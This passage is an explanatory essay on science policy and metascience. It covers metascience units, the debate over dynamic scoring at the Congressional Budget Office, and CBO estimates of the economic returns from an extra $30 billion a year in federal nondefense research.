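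The objection is weaker for rules that will outlast any particular AI model. Reviewers will probably still disagree about risky proposals in 2035, so a golden ticket trial that took five years would still be useful. Public agencies can also run such experiments. In 2024 the United Kingdom set up a metascience unit inside its main research funder, which has already produced evidence on awarding some grants by lottery and on having applicants review one another's proposals. IFP wants similar units at the major American science agencies, with the power to require pilots.

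### Economists and Congress

Williams also wants researchers to take more of their questions from policymakers. This is one reason she advises students to work in government for a while, where they can learn what an agency is trying to do and what limits it faces. When Clancy started as an economist at the Department of Agriculture, his employers asked him on his first day what new limits on antibiotics would mean for farming, and answering them became a two-year project. Economists there tried to guess which issues would matter in three to five years, so that the research would be ready in time. Such guesses must be much harder to make about AI.

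Her work for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) shows how slow this can be even when the question stays the same. In 2018, the office published a list of research that would help it estimate the effects of federal science spending. Members of Congress asked for such an estimate in 2025, and Campbell and colleagues published the updated methods in July 2026.

Congress needs estimates of this kind because the budget office usually assumes that a bill won't change the size of the economy when it calculates the bill's cost. The usual method does include many changes in behavior, such as more people getting a flu shot when it becomes cheaper. Dynamic scoring also includes the bill's effect on the size of the economy. Williams and Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the budget office, argued for using it on innovation policy in IFP's *A Serious Case for Dynamic Scoring* (2023).

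Their main example is a proposal to give more green cards to foreign scientists and engineers with advanced degrees. If total output cannot change, new immigrants can earn money only if people already in the country earn less. The budget office considers such a loss implausible, so it leaves out the immigrants' earnings and the taxes on them, but it still counts the benefits they receive. It therefore estimated that the proposal would cost $3.1 billion over ten years. For an earlier bill that also offered more green cards to such graduates, it counted the new workers and their taxes and estimated that deficits would fall by about $110 billion. Differences between the two bills are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

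Williams took a more cautious position a year later. In *Dynamic Scoring*, Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) write that they do not intend to argue for the method. The budget office publishes about 700 estimates a year and helps prepare thousands of private ones, and dynamic estimates take longer. House rules already call for them on very large bills, but only one of roughly 2,700 estimates between 2019 and early 2024 was for a bill big enough to qualify, and that bill's economic effects turned out to be negligible. Elmendorf and colleagues judge that economists know enough to score research spending this way, but not infrastructure permitting. A bill to put AI into laboratories would probably be closer to permitting for now, because few studies have measured AI's effect on discovery.

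### The returns to $30 billion a year

The Congressional Budget Office has applied this approach to research spending in general. Its *Preliminary Analysis* (2025) of federal investment in nondefense research considers an extra $30 billion a year for ten years. The government spent $88 billion on such research in 2024.

| Estimated effect | If Congress cuts other spending | If Congress borrows |
|---|---|---|
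| GDP in 2035 | 0.1% higher | 0.1% higher |
| GDP in 2055 | 0.8% higher | 0.8% higher |
| Total deficit, 2026–2035 | $31 billion smaller | $303 billion larger |
| Total deficit, 2026–2055 | 2.1% smaller | 1.1% smaller |

The gains come slowly because several delays follow one another. Agencies spend about three-quarters of the money in the first two years but take up to seven years to spend all of it. After that, the effect on productivity grows for about 15 years, as students finish their training and ideas turn into products. Businesses add about 25 cents of their own research spending for each federal dollar.

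These delays weaken the argument that dynamic scoring could win votes for science. Congress usually looks ten years ahead. In the first scenario, economic growth recovers only $31 billion of the $300 billion in that time, so even a dynamic score would show most of the cost and little of the benefit. Elmendorf and Williams were more hopeful in 2023, when they cited evidence that research during the space race raised output within a decade of its end. The delays also hide the damage from budget cuts. The office expects that damage to be about as large as the gains from an increase, and as slow to appear.

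The increase looks worthwhile over 30 years. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) reports that the 2026 update puts the gain, in today's terms, at $3.57 of GDP per federal dollar if Congress borrows the money and $3.82 if the increase does not add to the deficit. Only part of that GDP returns to the government as taxes. The figures also omit much of the value of longer and healthier lives, which is a serious omission because 56 percent of nondefense research money goes to biomedicine.

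The budget office based its timing of the returns on studies of past research, so AI could make them arrive sooner. But AI would have to speed up more than laboratory work, because some of the money that Congress provides for 2027 may not reach researchers until 2033.
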